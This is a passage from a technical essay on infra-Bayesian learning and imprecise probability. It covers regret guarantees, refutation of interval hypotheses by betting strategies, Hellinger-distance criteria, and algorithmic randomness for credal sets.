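In an online discussion of these definitions, Pathak suggested keeping the hypotheses as ordinary environments, each with exact probabilities, and using a credal set of probability distributions *over* those environments. The learner would then need low expected regret under every distribution in the set. If the set contains all distributions, this is the usual worst-case regret, and if it contains only one, it is Bayesian regret. The reply was that this does not address non-realizability at all. Suppose every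 environment in the class is a coin with a fixed chance of heads. A coin with doubling runs is not in the class, so neither a distribution over the fixed coins nor a set of such distributions gives a guarantee about it. In infra-Bayesianism, the sets are inside the hypotheses, so an environment that no one has described exactly can still satisfy one of them.

Another participant asked how anyone can put a prior over hypotheses when the truth is outside the hypothesis space. Kosoy answered that the class probably contains a non-trivial hypothesis that is a coarsening of the truth, and that this is the whole point. One can imagine starting with an intractable prior that favors simple environments, then replacing each environment with a coarser, tractable hypothesis. The weights also determine how much regret the learner can have for each hypothesis. If a hypothesis has a weight of 1/100 and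 the weighted average regret is 0.001 per round, the regret for that hypothesis is at most 0.1 per round.

A separate objection is that learning may not require the agent to run its hypotheses. Suppose a class contains two functions, both infeasible to compute in general but known to differ on one easy input. The learner can identify the correct one from a single observation. Kosoy accepted that the difficulty of learning depends on the whole class and not on the complexity of its members, but she thought this hardly mattered in practice, because she found it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

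This seems right as an argument against complete hypotheses, but it gives less support to the word "probably" in her other answer. A useful coarse hypothesis may be out of reach, just as a complete true one is, and the traffic example shows how much depends on which coarse truth the class contains.

### What low regret still permits

In 2023 a sympathetic critic worked through the theorems and concluded that the guarantees then available were weak. In the main counterexample, the agent loses nothing for playing action X and 1 for playing action Y. It also loses 10 whenever the observation is 1, but its actions don't affect the observations, so Y is always a mistake. Each hypothesis is an interval for the probability of observing a 1. The learner plays Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to X as soon as the pattern breaks.

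This foolish learner has low regret under every hypothesis in the class. If the upper end of the interval is below 0.99, each further pair in the pattern has a probability of at most 0.99, so the learner plays Y for at most about 200 rounds on average. If the upper end is higher, 1s occur as often as the interval allows in the worst environment, and the agent loses at least 9.9 per round. Under the alternating pattern it loses only 6 per round, including the loss from playing Y, so the pattern doesn't make the worst case worse. But in an environment that does alternate, the learner plays Y forever. The only true interval there is [0, 1], which guarantees only that the loss is at most 10 per round.

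A richer hypothesis class can rule out this behavior. Suppose the observation is 1 in exactly those rounds whose number is not divisible by any square greater than 1, which is about 61 percent of rounds. A learner that always plays Y loses about 7.08 per round. One true hypothesis is that every fourth observation is 0 and the rest are free. It guarantees a loss of at most 7.5 per round, so a learner can have low regret under it and still always play Y. If the hypothesis also requires every ninth observation to be 0, the guaranteed limit falls to 6.67, and a learner with low regret can no longer always play Y. In general, low regret rules out a repeated mistake only if the average loss from repeating it exceeds the lowest limit guaranteed by any true hypothesis in the class.

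The critic illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. After the agent has had enough good luck that none of its hypotheses explains, the guarantee no longer rules out that it will touch the stove. A defender can reply that natural learning algorithms follow the best policy of some still-plausible hypothesis, so they would touch the stove only if such a hypothesis made that worthwhile. This is a reason to trust those algorithms, but it doesn't follow from their regret bounds.

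A possible remedy is to add hypotheses that limit the average harm from everything unrelated to the stove, but the average has to be over some period. A hypothesis such as "at least 35 good observations in every 100 rounds" fails in an environment whose good and bad runs keep getting longer, like those of the doubling coin. Kosoy also found that when the reward is the only feedback, hypotheses that just bound the expected reward often lead to poor regret guarantees.

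Work since 2023 has mainly improved regret rates and extended the results to more problems. Earlier results often showed only that average regret eventually goes to zero. In a 2024 thesis, Kosoy proved that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds in a broad family of problems, which includes the traffic and patient examples and allows infinitely many actions. Appel and Kosoy then developed a general theory and, for episodic tasks, reduced the growth of regret over T episodes from about T^(2/3) to about √T, although their algorithm is not computationally efficient. These results still measure regret against the maximin value of a true hypothesis, so the learner in the alternating environment can satisfy them while it keeps playing Y.

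## Whether a hypothesis that survives every bettor must be true

If a coin's chance of heads is 0.7 on every toss, the hypothesis [0.4, 0.6] is false by membership, and Skeptic can become infinitely rich by betting against it. Now suppose the chance of heads on toss t is 0.6 + 0.3/t, which is 0.9 on the first toss, 0.75 on the second and 0.63 on the tenth. The chance always stays above 0.6, so the hypothesis is false on every toss, but no Skeptic can become infinitely rich betting against it, even one who knows the formula. The membership and betting criteria therefore disagree, and it is possible to calculate exactly how far from the truth a hypothesis can be and still survive.

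This answer covers round-by-round hypotheses with finitely many outcomes in each round. It treats the environment as a probability measure, which gives a probability to every event in the infinite sequence, including the event that a given Skeptic gets rich. Having finitely many outcomes keeps the mathematics simple. A credal set and the prices it determines then contain the same information, since upper expectations correspond one to one with closed convex sets of distributions, as T'Joens, De Bock and de Cooman (2020) recall in *Game-Theoretic Upper Expectations for Discrete-Time Finite-State Uncertain Processes*.

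### A true hypothesis survives

If the environment's distribution lies in the credal set after every history, Skeptic's permitted bets have no expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the probability that her capital ever reaches c times its starting value is then at most 1/c. Since this holds for every c, the probability that her capital grows without bound is zero.

The proof needs membership only after histories that the environment can produce. It also needs only that the capital is not expected to grow, which is useful because combined bets often lose money. With the interval [0.4, 0.6], a ticket on heads and a ticket on tails each cost 0.6. Each bet alone breaks even under some distribution in the set, but the two together cost 1.2 and pay 1. Shafer, Vovk and Takemura (2009), in *Lévy's zero-one law in game-theoretic probability*, prefer supermartingales to martingales for this reason,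 since the sum of two martingales may not be a martingale.

"Growing without bound" could mean that the capital eventually exceeds every bound but may crash in between, or that it tends to infinity. Vovk (2007), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, shows that the difference doesn't matter. Skeptic can set aside 1 unit whenever the capital she is betting with exceeds 2, and keep betting with the rest. If the original strategy's capital exceeds every bound, she does this infinitely often, and her savings go to infinity.

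### The distance from a credal set

To say how wrong a false hypothesis is in a given round, one needs a distance between distributions. The squared Hellinger distance between m and v is

1 − Σ √(m(x) v(x)),

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. It is 0 if the distributions are equal and 1 if no outcome is possible under both. Appel and Kosoy use the same scaling, while Vovk's versions are two or four times as large. For coins with chances of heads of 0.7 and 0.6, the squared distance is 1 − √0.42 − √0.12, or about 0.0055. Near 0.6, a small gap of δ between the chances gives a squared distance of about δ²/1.92, so a gap half as large counts only a quarter as much.

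The distance from m to a credal set is the distance from m to the set's nearest member, which exists because the set is closed. Appel and Kosoy extend this by defining the distance from one credal set to another as the largest distance from any member of the first set to the second set. This distance is zero when the first set is contained in the second, and it is not symmetric.

### The projection lemma

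Vovk's results on Hellinger distance, described below, concern two forecasters who each announce a single distribution. A brief search in October 2026 found no version for credal sets, so the lemma in this subsection and the extension it makes possible are original derivations.

Let m be the real distribution in some round, v the nearest member of the credal set, and d² the squared distance between them. The lemma is that a payoff of √(m(x)/v(x)) on outcome x has an upper expectation of at most 1 − d².

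To prove it, write A(u) for Σ √(m(x) u(x)). The squared distance from m to u is 1 − A(u), so v is the member for which A is largest. Now take any other member u and move a small fraction ε of the way from v toward u. Because the set is convex, the mixture (1 − ε)v + εu also belongs to it, so A cannot be larger there than at v. To first order, the change in A is

(ε/2) Σ (u(x) − v(x)) √(m(x)/v(x)),

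which therefore cannot be positive. Rearranging gives

Σ u(x) √(m(x)/v(x)) ≤ Σ v(x) √(m(x)/v(x)) = Σ √(m(x) v(x)) = 1 − d².

The left side is the payoff's expected value under u. Since u could be any member, the upper expectation is at most 1 − d².

Outcomes to which v gives probability zero need separate treatment. Suppose m and u both give such an outcome positive probability. Then a small step from v toward u would increase A by an amount proportional to √ε, which outweighs all the changes proportional to ε, so v would not be the nearest member. Therefore, if v gives probability zero to an outcome that can really happen, every member of the credal set does too, and Skeptic can get tickets on that outcome for nothing.

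For the coin with a real chance of 0.7, the nearest member is 0.6. The payoff is √(7/6) ≈ 1.080 on heads and √(3/4) ≈ 0.866 on tails. Its expected value is 0.952 if the chance of heads is 0.4, and 0.9945, which is 1 − d², if the chance is 0.6. Skeptic can divide the payoff by 0.9945 and the bet is still permitted. It then multiplies her capital by 1.086 on heads and by 0.871 on tails. This is the same as spending about 13 percent of her capital on heads tickets, compared with 25 percent in the earlier example.

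It matters that v is the nearest member. If Skeptic built the same bet from a chance of 0.5, which is also in the interval, her factors would be 1.209 and 0.791. A coin with a chance of 0.6 would then give her an expected profit of about 4 percent per toss, so this bet is not available under the hypothesis.

### Getting rich when the squared distances add up to infinity

Suppose Skeptic knows the rule that generates the environment's probabilities. In each round she multiplies her capital by √(m(x)/v(x)) / (1 − d²), which the lemma permits. To see how fast her capital grows, imagine a second bettor who bets at the environment's real probabilities and multiplies her capital by √(v(x)/m(x)) / (1 − d²). This factor has expected value 1 under m, so the second bettor's bet is fair.

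Whatever the outcome, the two square roots cancel when the factors are multiplied together. After n rounds, therefore,

Skeptic's capital × second bettor's capital = Π 1/(1 − d_t²)² ≥ exp(2 Σ d_t²),

where d_t² is the squared distance in round t. The equation is due to Vovk, and Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, gives a short proof for two forecasters. He presents it as a version of Jeffreys's law, according to which two forecasters can both withstand betting only if their forecasts become close. Here the environment takes the place of one forecaster and the nearest members take the place of the other. The projection lemma adds that the bet against the nearest member is also available at the credal set's less generous prices.

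Because the second bettor plays at the real probabilities, she has at most a 5 percent chance of ever multiplying her capital by 20. So with probability at least 95 percent, Skeptic has at least exp(2 Σ d_t²)/20 after every round. If the squared distances add up to infinity, so does this lower bound. Replacing 20 with a larger number brings the probability as close to 1 as one likes, so in that case Skeptic becomes infinitely rich with probability one.

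Knowing the rule is a strong requirement, but it is appropriate here. To survive every bettor, a hypothesis must withstand the strategy a fully informed critic would have fixed in advance, even if no actual critic would have thought of it.

The square-root bet wins more slowly than the earlier bet. Against the coin with a chance of 0.7, it gains 0.0163 nats per toss on average, compared with 0.0216 for the earlier bet, so a twentyfold gain takes about 183 tosses instead of 139. The earlier bet used the likelihood ratio, m(x)/v(x), and its average log growth is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ m(x) ln(m(x)/v(x)). Vovk (2023) notes that, under natural conditions, the sum of these divergences describes how fast a bettor's log capital can grow in the long run. The advantage of the square-root bet is that it satisfies the equation above exactly for every sequence of outcomes.

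### Why no one gets rich when the sum is finite

Now suppose the squared distances have a finite sum, and the environment never produces an outcome the credal set excludes. Let V be the environment that uses the nearest member of the credal set after every history. V belongs to the hypothesis because a round-by-round hypothesis allows any choice of members in different rounds (a hypothesis that also links the rounds might not allow this). Since a true hypothesis survives, the probability under V that a given Skeptic becomes infinitely rich is zero.

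One measure is *absolutely continuous* with respect to another if it gives probability zero to every event that has probability zero under the other. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) use this definition in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*. If the real environment is absolutely continuous with respect to V, then it, like V, gives probability zero to Skeptic's becoming infinitely rich.

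In 1948, Shizuo Kakutani found when this happens for independent rounds. His theorem, restated in *Cameron-Martin theorems for sequences of symmetric Cauchy-distributed random variables* (2016), compares two infinite sequences of independent outcomes. In each round, the two distributions must give probability zero to the same events. If the sum of −ln(1 − d_t²) is finite, the two sequences' measures are absolutely continuous with respect to each other. If the sum is infinite, the measures are *singular*, meaning that some event has probability one under the first and zero under the second. When every d_t² is below 1, the sum is finite exactly when the sum of the d_t² is finite. Kakutani was the first to solve the problem for measures of this kind, according to *Absolute continuity and singularity of two probability measures on a filtered space* (2008).

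But if the environment depends on its own history, the distances depend on earlier outcomes, so their sum is random. Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev covered this case in 1977. As Vovk (2007) states their criterion, the real environment is absolutely continuous with respect to V exactly when the sum of squared distances is finite with probability one under the real environment. The criterion assumes that V gives positive probability to every finite history the environment can produce. The projection lemma guarantees this, because the nearest member excludes a possible outcome only when the whole credal set does. The criterion is "predictable", meaning that each squared distance is known before the outcome of its round.

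Vovk derives the criterion from a betting argument that also limits how much Skeptic can win. The argument uses a copycat who bets at the environment's real probabilities, m. Whenever Skeptic's bet would multiply her capital by f(x), the copycat's bet multiplies his by f(x) v(x)/m(x). This bet is permitted because the factor's expected value under m is no more than that of f under v, which is at most 1. The copycat's capital is therefore Skeptic's capital divided by the accumulated likelihood ratio, the product of m(x)/v(x) over the outcomes so far. By Ville's inequality, the copycat's capital stays bounded with probability one, so whatever strategy Skeptic uses, her capital can exceed the likelihood ratio by at most some finite factor.

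The rest of the proof shows that the likelihood ratio itself stays bounded. Its logarithm is a sum with one term per round. In any round, the probability that m(x)/v(x) exceeds e is at most a constant times d², so if the sum of the squared distances is finite, this happens only finitely often. If each term is capped at 1, its mean and mean square are also at most a constant times d², which keeps the total from growing without bound.

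The argument applies even when the sum is finite for some sequences and infinite for others. With probability one, Skeptic's square-root bet makes her infinitely rich if the sum is infinite, and no strategy fixed in advance does so if it is finite.

A hypothesis can also be refuted by an outcome it excludes. In the repeated-bits example, suppose that the second bit of pair n fails to repeat the first with probability 1/(n + 1)². The probability that no failure ever occurs is the product (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)…, which equals 1/2. Vovk allows infinite payoffs on events with a price of zero, so a Skeptic who holds a ticket on failure in every pair becomes infinitely rich with probability 1/2. Otherwise, neither she nor any other bettor gains anything. The hypothesis therefore survives with probability only 1/2, even though the squared distances have a finite sum.

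### Two drifting coins

For the coin with a chance of 0.6 + 0.3/t, the nearest member of [0.4, 0.6] is always 0.6. The squared distance on toss t is about 0.047/t², though somewhat larger in the first few tosses. These squared distances sum to about 0.097 over infinitely many tosses, so the hypothesis survives every Skeptic. If the chance is instead 0.6 + 0.3/√t, it still starts at 0.9 and approaches 0.6, but more slowly. The squared distance on toss t is then about 0.047/t. The sum of 1/t is infinite, so a well-informed Skeptic becomes infinitely rich.

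The table shows how a Skeptic who knows the formula does with the likelihood-ratio bet. The Skeptic starts with capital of 1, and typical capital means the exponential of the average log capital.

| Tosses so far | Latest chance, 0.6 + 0.3/t | Typical capital | Latest chance, 0.6 + 0.3/√t | Typical capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.40 | 0.695 | 1.85 |
| 100 | 0.603 | 1.42 | 0.63 | 2.84 |
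| 10,000 | 0.60003 | 1.42 | 0.603 | 6.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6000003 | 1.42 | 0.6003 | 16.0 |

Against the first coin, Skeptic's expected log gain over the whole infinite sequence is 0.35 nats, nearly all of it from the first ten tosses. Against the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence on toss t is about 0.1875/t. The sum up to toss T is about 0.1875 ln T plus a constant, so her capital grows roughly as T to the power 0.19. (With the square-root bet, the power would be 0.14.) A hundred times as many tosses multiply her capital by about 2.4, and her expected log gain reaches ln 20, a twentyfold gain, after about 3.3 million tosses. Luck matters about as much at that point as it did against the coin with a constant chance of 0.7.

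In a million tosses, the first coin is expected to give about four more heads than a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads, so someone who relies on the hypothesis and bets on tails every time would be expected to win about four fewer bets than it predicts. The standard deviation of the number of heads is about 490, so the excess is impossible to detect.

The second coin is expected to give about 600 extra heads in a million tosses and 6,000 in a hundred million, but each excess is only about 1.2 standard deviations. A single test on the total number of heads would therefore never become decisive. Skeptic gets rich because she collects a little evidence from the first hundred tosses, a little more from the next 9,900, and so on without end. More generally, if the chance of heads on toss t is 0.6 + 0.3/t^a with a positive power a, the hypothesis is refuted exactly when a is at most 1/2, because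 the squared gaps shrink like 1/t^(2a).

Any Skeptic's chance of winning a lot against the first coin is also limited. Vovk (2023) gives an explicit bound for the χ² distance, Σ (m(x) − v(x))²/v(x). If a bettor multiplies her capital by K against v, another bettor can multiply hers by at least √(K/X) against m, where X is the product of 1 + χ² over the rounds. For this coin, χ² is 0.375/t² and X never exceeds 1.74. Nobody is likely to win much against the real probabilities, so the chance that a Skeptic ever multiplies her capital by K is at most √(1.74/K). For a factor of 1,000, this is 4.2 percent. Ville's inequality would have given 0.1 percent if the coin had stayed inside the interval, so the drift allows somewhat better odds than a true hypothesis would. Both limits go to zero as K increases. In 2007, Vovk called it an open problem whether such a bound exists for the Hellinger distance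 itself.

### What survival establishes

A hypothesis that survives every bettor need not be true. If its credal sets exclude nothing that can happen, survival with probability one means that the environment's squared distances from those sets have a finite sum with probability one. The environment is then close enough to some member of the hypothesis that it never produces an event which that member rules out, but it may still lie outside the credal set in every round.

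A finite sum can also be large. Suppose a coin has a 0.9 chance of heads on the first 100 tosses and 0.5 afterwards. The squared distances add up to about 6.5, so no Skeptic becomes infinitely rich, and the infinite criterion never refutes the hypothesis [0.4, 0.6]. But a Skeptic who knows the chances gains 0.226 nats per toss over the first 100 tosses, which typically multiplies her capital by more than six billion, far above the 100 or 1,000 that Shafer suggests might be conclusive. For a finite record, the size of the sum is more informative than whether it would converge.

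The square-root bet connects that size to Skeptic's winnings. Suppose she knows the coin's real chances and bets this way for 10,000 tosses. By the earlier bound, there is at most a 5 percent chance that she ends with no more than she started with and the squared distances add up to more than 1.5. Huttegger and colleagues list an inequality which implies that the squared gap between two coins' chances is at most twice their squared Hellinger distance. If the sum is at most 1.5, the squared gaps between the real chances and the interval add up to at most 3, so the typical gap (the root mean square) is at most about 0.017. This usefully limits how wrong the hypothesis can have been, although every one of the 10,000 chances may have been outside the interval.

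## Whether the verdict is about one sequence or about a probability measure

A machine could play back an endless recording of fair coin tosses, one toss at a time. Someone who had never heard the recording could not tell the playback from a live coin. But the machine is deterministic, so its chance of heads on each toss is either 0 or 1, and the hypothesis [0.4, 0.6] is false by membership, as it was for a coin governed by the laws of mechanics. The same hypothesis is true for the live coin, whose chance of heads is always 0.5.

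A Skeptic who bets on the playback wins and loses exactly what she would have on the live tosses, because the outcomes are the same. The squared Hellinger distance from the machine's chances to the interval is 1 − √0.6, or about 0.23, on every toss. These distances add up to infinity, so by the earlier result a fully informed Skeptic becomes infinitely rich. She stakes everything on the next recorded outcome and multiplies her capital by 5/3 each time. But almost surely no computer program can generate such a recording, and then no program can carry out her strategy. So whether bets refute the hypothesis depends on whether the possible Skeptics include someone who has the recording.

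### Skeptics limited to computer programs

Algorithmic randomness theory studies what it means for a single infinite sequence to be random, and it limits Skeptic to strategies that a program can implement. De Cooman and De Bock extended the theory from exact probabilities to intervals in *Computable Randomness is Inherently Imprecise* (2017) and developed the idea further in *Randomness is Inherently Imprecise* (2021). Under their definition, a sequence is random for [0.4, 0.6] if no implementable strategy that obeys the interval's prices and avoids debt makes Skeptic's capital grow without bound along that sequence. The definition fixes the set of strategies before anyone looks at the sequence, so none can be added to fit it. It also doesn't use the probabilities that produced the sequence.

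Random sequences exist because there are only countably many programs. Each implementable strategy has probability zero of making Skeptic infinitely rich against the live fair coin, and a countable union of events of probability zero also has probability zero. The recording is therefore random for [0.4, 0.6] with probability one. Persiau, De Bock and de Cooman (2022), in *On the (dis)similarities between stationary imprecise and non-stationary precise uncertainty models*, recall that every forecasting system, computable or not, has at least one random sequence.

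"Implementable" can mean several things. For *computable randomness*, a program must be able to calculate Skeptic's capital to any desired accuracy. *Schnorr randomness* uses the same strategies but counts only capital that grows without bound at a rate a program can calculate, so more sequences qualify as random. For *Martin-Löf randomness*, a program only has to produce rising lower bounds that converge to Skeptic's capital, and need not calculate how close they are. This allows more strategies, so fewer sequences qualify as random.

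De Cooman and colleagues prove that, for computable interval forecasts that never give an outcome probability zero, Skeptic has a single betting strategy, fixed in advance, whose capital grows without bound on every sequence that is not Martin-Löf random. "Refuted" therefore has a definite meaning for each infinite sequence, although in general a program can only approximate this capital from below.

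### Pseudorandom sequences

A computer's random number generator calculates all its outcomes from a short starting number called a seed. Persiau and colleagues prove that no sequence a program can produce is random for an interval that excludes both 0 and 1, since Skeptic could run the program and bet on its next output. The sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, … is random only for the interval [0, 1], which allows any probability.

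An original calculation shows that even a Skeptic who doesn't know the seed can win in principle. Suppose she knows the generator, whose seed has 128 bits. She divides her capital equally among all 2^128 seeds and bets each share on the outcomes that seed would produce. The share for the right seed grows by a factor of 5/3 per toss, so after 180 tosses it is worth more than 20 times her whole starting capital. But she has to run the generator from about 3.4 × 10^38 seeds, which takes about ten trillion years at a billion billion seeds per second.

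Unlimited computing time would not make this method work against the recording, because a Skeptic who divides her capital among all possible sequences loses money on every toss, as in the earlier ten-toss example. A Skeptic with enough resources can refute the generator's outputs, but no program can refute the recording, however long it runs.

An observer cannot tell which of the two she is seeing from any finite number of tosses, because a program containing a list of the outcomes so far could always have produced them. Randomness in this sense is a property of the infinite sequence.

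### Random for the set and random for a member

The playback machine lies outside the set [0.4, 0.6], but its output is typical of a fair coin, which lies inside. This suggests a weaker form of membership, which requires only that the observed sequence be typical of *some* member of the hypothesis. Tests agree with this weaker form under quite general conditions.

The tests go back to Leonid Levin's 1973 work and apply to a class of probability measures on infinite sequences. A test gives each sequence a score between 0 and infinity, and the expected score must be at most 1 under every measure in the class. The score is like the payoff of a ticket that costs 1 before the first toss and is not underpriced under any of these measures. If a sequence's score exceeds a given number, a program must be able to confirm this from a finite beginning of the sequence. A sequence is *uniformly random*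 for the class if no test gives it an infinite score.

The class also has to be *effectively compact*, which means that it is compact in the ordinary mathematical sense and a program can list every finite collection of regions that covers it. A region here is the set of measures that satisfy a finite list of conditions of the form "the probability of this finite string lies strictly between these two fractions". For sequences of bits, it is enough that a program can eventually recognize every measure outside the class from accurate enough values of its probabilities for finite strings. The coin hypothesis meets this condition because any measure outside it gives heads a conditional chance above 0.6 or below 0.4 after some history of positive probability, and a program can detect this from accurate enough values.

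Under the theorem, a sequence is uniformly random for an effectively compact class exactly when it is uniformly random for at least one member. Persiau and colleagues cite the theorem from Laurent Bienvenu, Peter Gács, Mathieu Hoyrup, Cristobal Rojas and Alexander Shen. A standard argument for it starts by giving each member of the class a score that measures how untypical the sequence is of that member and has an expected value of at most 1 under it. One such score is, up to a constant factor, at least as large as all the others, so it is enough to use that one. The test for the whole class is the smallest of the members' scores. Its expected value under any member is at most 1, because it never exceeds that member's own score. Since the class is compact, some member attains the smallest score, so this score is finite exactly when the sequence is typical of some member.

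The theorem can fail without compactness. Suppose the class contains every coin with a fixed chance of heads *strictly* between 0.4 and 0.6, and the sequence comes from tossing a coin whose chance of heads is 0.6. Every test for the class has an expected score of at most 1 under each coin in the class and therefore, by continuity, also under the 0.6 coin, so the sequence almost surely passes every test. But its long-run frequency of heads is 60 percent, so it isn't typical of any coin in the class.

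### From tests to bets

These tests are bets on the whole sequence, while Skeptic bets one toss at a time. De Cooman and colleagues use Martin-Löf tests to connect the two. A Martin-Löf test is a series of sets of sequences, listed by a program, in which the n-th set has upper probability at most 1/2^n. A sequence fails the test if it is in every set. If the interval forecasts are computable, a sequence passes every Martin-Löf test exactly when it is uniformly random for the class of measures those forecasts allow.

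For every forecasting system, if a betting strategy makes Skeptic infinitely rich along a sequence, the sequence also fails a Martin-Löf test. This follows from Ville's inequality, which bounds the upper probability that her capital ever exceeds 2^n. The proof of the converse turns a test into a strategy. For each n ≥ 1, Skeptic buys a ticket that pays 1 if the sequence lies in the test's n-th set. The tickets cost at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 in total. If the sequence lies in all the sets, the value of each ticket eventually rises to 1, so the total value of her tickets grows without bound.

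This converse requires the forecasts to be computable, so that a program can approximate the ticket prices, and *non-degenerate*, meaning that the forecaster never declares one outcome certain. Without non-degeneracy, a single "impossible" outcome could make infinitely many tickets worth 1 at once, and De Cooman and colleagues allow only finite capital.

The coin hypothesis satisfies both conditions, so for [0.4, 0.6] a sequence withstands every Skeptic of the Martin-Löf kind exactly when it is uniformly random for some environment in the set. The repeated-bits hypothesis is degenerate because it makes every second bit certain. If even one second bit fails to repeat the bit before it, the sequence fails a Martin-Löf test. But a Skeptic who holds finitely many tickets on that failure gains only a finite amount, so the sequence still counts as random under the finite-capital definition. Vovk's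 convention of allowing infinite payoffs on events with a price of zero removes this discrepancy.

### A precise rule with the same random sequences

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.4 on odd tosses and 0.6 on even ones. A recording of its tosses is random for the interval [0.4, 0.6] but not for any single number, because a Skeptic can bet on odd and even tosses separately. The imprecision clearly comes from the description, because a single forecast for all tosses has to be an interval, while the alternating rule gives exact chances and describes the tosses better.

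De Cooman and De Bock show that this explanation doesn't always work. Some sequences are random for [0.4, 0.6] but not for any *computable* rule that gives exact chances, whether or not the chances change from toss to toss. These sequences also aren't random for any computable rule that forecasts intervals if all the intervals are shorter than 0.2 by some fixed margin. De Cooman and De Bock conclude that randomness is "inherently imprecise".

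But the restriction to computable rules matters. Persiau and colleagues prove that for every constant interval of positive length, some non-computable rule has exactly the same random sequences as the interval. This rule forecasts an exact chance from within the interval on every toss, and the chance changes from toss to toss.

The rule for [0.4, 0.6] uses an auxiliary sequence of bits. This sequence is random in the sense that the long-run frequency of 1s stays away from 0 and 1 in the rounds picked out by any suitable selection procedure. There are countably many such procedures, including all those in which a program chooses the rounds in advance. The rule forecasts a chance of 0.4 whenever the auxiliary bit is 0 and 0.6 whenever it is 1.

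Every bet that the interval permits is also permitted under this switching rule, so a sequence that is random for the rule is random for the interval. For the other direction, take an implementable strategy that obeys the switching rule's prices on every toss:

1. If one of its bets has a positive expected profit at a chance of 0.4, the rule's forecast on that toss must be 0.6, since otherwise the bet would be forbidden. The auxiliary bit is therefore 1.
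2. If this happened on infinitely many tosses, those tosses would form a selection in which the auxiliary bit is always 1. The way Persiau and colleagues chose the auxiliary sequence rules this out.
3. By the same reasoning, only finitely many tosses can have a bet with a positive expected profit at a chance of 0.6.
4. From some toss onward, then, no bet has a positive expected profit at either chance, so the interval permits all of them. Skeptic can sit out the early tosses and copy the later bets on a smaller scale. If the original strategy makes its owner infinitely rich, so does the copy.

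When applied to the interval [0, 1], the construction gives a single rule for which *every* sequence is random. On each toss the rule assigns probability 1 to either heads or tails, and along most sequences it is wrong infinitely often. But no implementable strategy can exploit its mistakes, because no program can determine on which tosses a ticket on heads is free.

### Whether the imprecision is in the world

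These results mean that a sequence of outcomes can't prove the world either precise or imprecise. Whenever a sequence is random for a constant interval, it is also random for a rule that gives exact chances within that interval, so both fit the data equally well. For some sequences, though, every *computable* description must be imprecise, and people and machines can only work with computable descriptions. Persiau and colleagues take the same practical view. To learn the switching rule from data, someone would have to learn the auxiliary sequence, which has no finite description, whereas to learn the interval they would only have to estimate its two end points.

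There is another reason not to treat the two models as interchangeable. In the equivalence proof, Skeptic's program takes only the past outcomes as input, not the forecasts. De Cooman and colleagues note that their definitions do not give Skeptic non-computable forecasts as extra information. But in the betting game described earlier, Skeptic sees the prices before she bets.

This changes the result, according to an original calculation. Suppose the outcomes come from the fair-coin recording, made independently of the auxiliary sequence, and the switching rule announces each forecast in advance. When it announces 0.4, Skeptic bets on heads so that her capital is multiplied by 0.5/0.4 if she is right and by 0.5/0.6 if she is wrong. When it announces 0.6, she makes the same bet on tails. She gains 0.0204 nats per toss on average and multiplies her capital by 20 in about 147 tosses. The interval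 forecast is the same on every toss, so seeing it gives her no advantage.

The models also lead to different decisions. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 on heads costs 0.50. Someone who believes the switching rule buys one whenever the forecast is 0.6 and expects to gain 0.10 each time, but on the fair-coin recording she gains nothing on average. Someone who uses the interval and values the ticket at its worst-case expected payout, 0.40, doesn't buy.

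### What evidence could settle it

The fair-coin recording is random for several rules that disagree about the chances:

| Rule for the next toss | Chance of heads | Inside [0.4, 0.6]? | Is the recording random for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live fair coin | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Switching rule | 0.4 or 0.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Playback machine | 0 or 1 | No | Yes |
| Biased coin | 0.7 | No | No |

Persiau and colleagues also show that every sequence is random for the rule that predicts it perfectly, as the third row illustrates. If a forecaster gives probability 1 to each outcome that then occurs, Skeptic can't gain from any permitted bet.

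A defender of refutation by betting can conclude that the environment's "actual probabilities" are a fiction. The first three rules differ in the chances they assign on every toss, but no implementable strategy can use the recording to reject any of them. On this view, it is a mistake to call the hypothesis [0.4, 0.6] false just because the outcomes come from a machine.

A defender of membership can answer that a bettor sees only one sample. The rules in the table differ in what else could have happened, and this can matter to someone who wants to use the hypothesis again. Restarting the playback machine produces the same sequence, while flipping a live coin again produces a new one.

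A restart would therefore provide evidence. A Skeptic who wrote down the first run can bet everything on seeing it again. If the machine is playing the recording, she multiplies her capital by more than 21 in six tosses. If the coin is live, she loses everything within those six tosses with probability 63/64. Interleaving two runs of the recording toss by toss gives a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it. This sequence is not random for [0.4, 0.6], so an implementable strategy can refute a hypothesis that no such strategy could refute on a single run.

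Information from outside the sequence can also help. An engineer who opens the machine and finds the recording can bet in ways that no program could given only the past tosses. For a pseudorandom generator, finding the seed would be enough. In a decision problem, trying a different action can provide evidence.

If the environment runs only once and nobody can look inside it, there is no such evidence. Saying that the chances were really 0 and 1 then makes no difference to anyone who must decide by a computable method from past outcomes alone, and the betting view seems better. The case for membership is stronger when someone will rely on the hypothesis in another run or for an action not yet taken. Kosoy's doctor is between these two cases. She can prescribe a different dose next month, but she can't repeat last month with that dose, so what she learns about the new dose depends on assuming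 the two months are alike.

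## Constraints on each round and constraints on the whole sequence

A factory makes two kinds of coin, one with a 0.1 chance of heads and the other with a 0.9 chance. A player receives one without knowing which kind it is. Her hypothesis is that the chance of heads is either 0.1 on every toss or 0.9 on every toss. To turn this into a credal set, she adds the mixtures of the two, in which a lottery picks the coin before the first toss. This hypothesis links the rounds, since the thousandth toss must have the same chance of heads as the first. Round-by-round hypotheses can't express such a link. The earlier result applies only to round-by-round hypotheses, which survive when their squared distances from the environment have a finite sum.

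A hypothesis that links rounds is true only if the environment's distribution over *whole sequences* belongs to the set. Checking one toss at a time is not enough. After any history, the chance of heads under the mixtures can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on the odds of the lottery, so a toss-by-toss check would accept any coin whose chance of heads stays in this interval.

Suppose the coin has a 0.1 chance of heads on odd tosses and a 0.9 chance on even ones. In the long run, half the tosses come up heads, but every member of the hypothesis implies a share of either 10 or 90 percent. The hypothesis is therefore false, and an observer could tell this after enough tosses.

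### What a single capital can test

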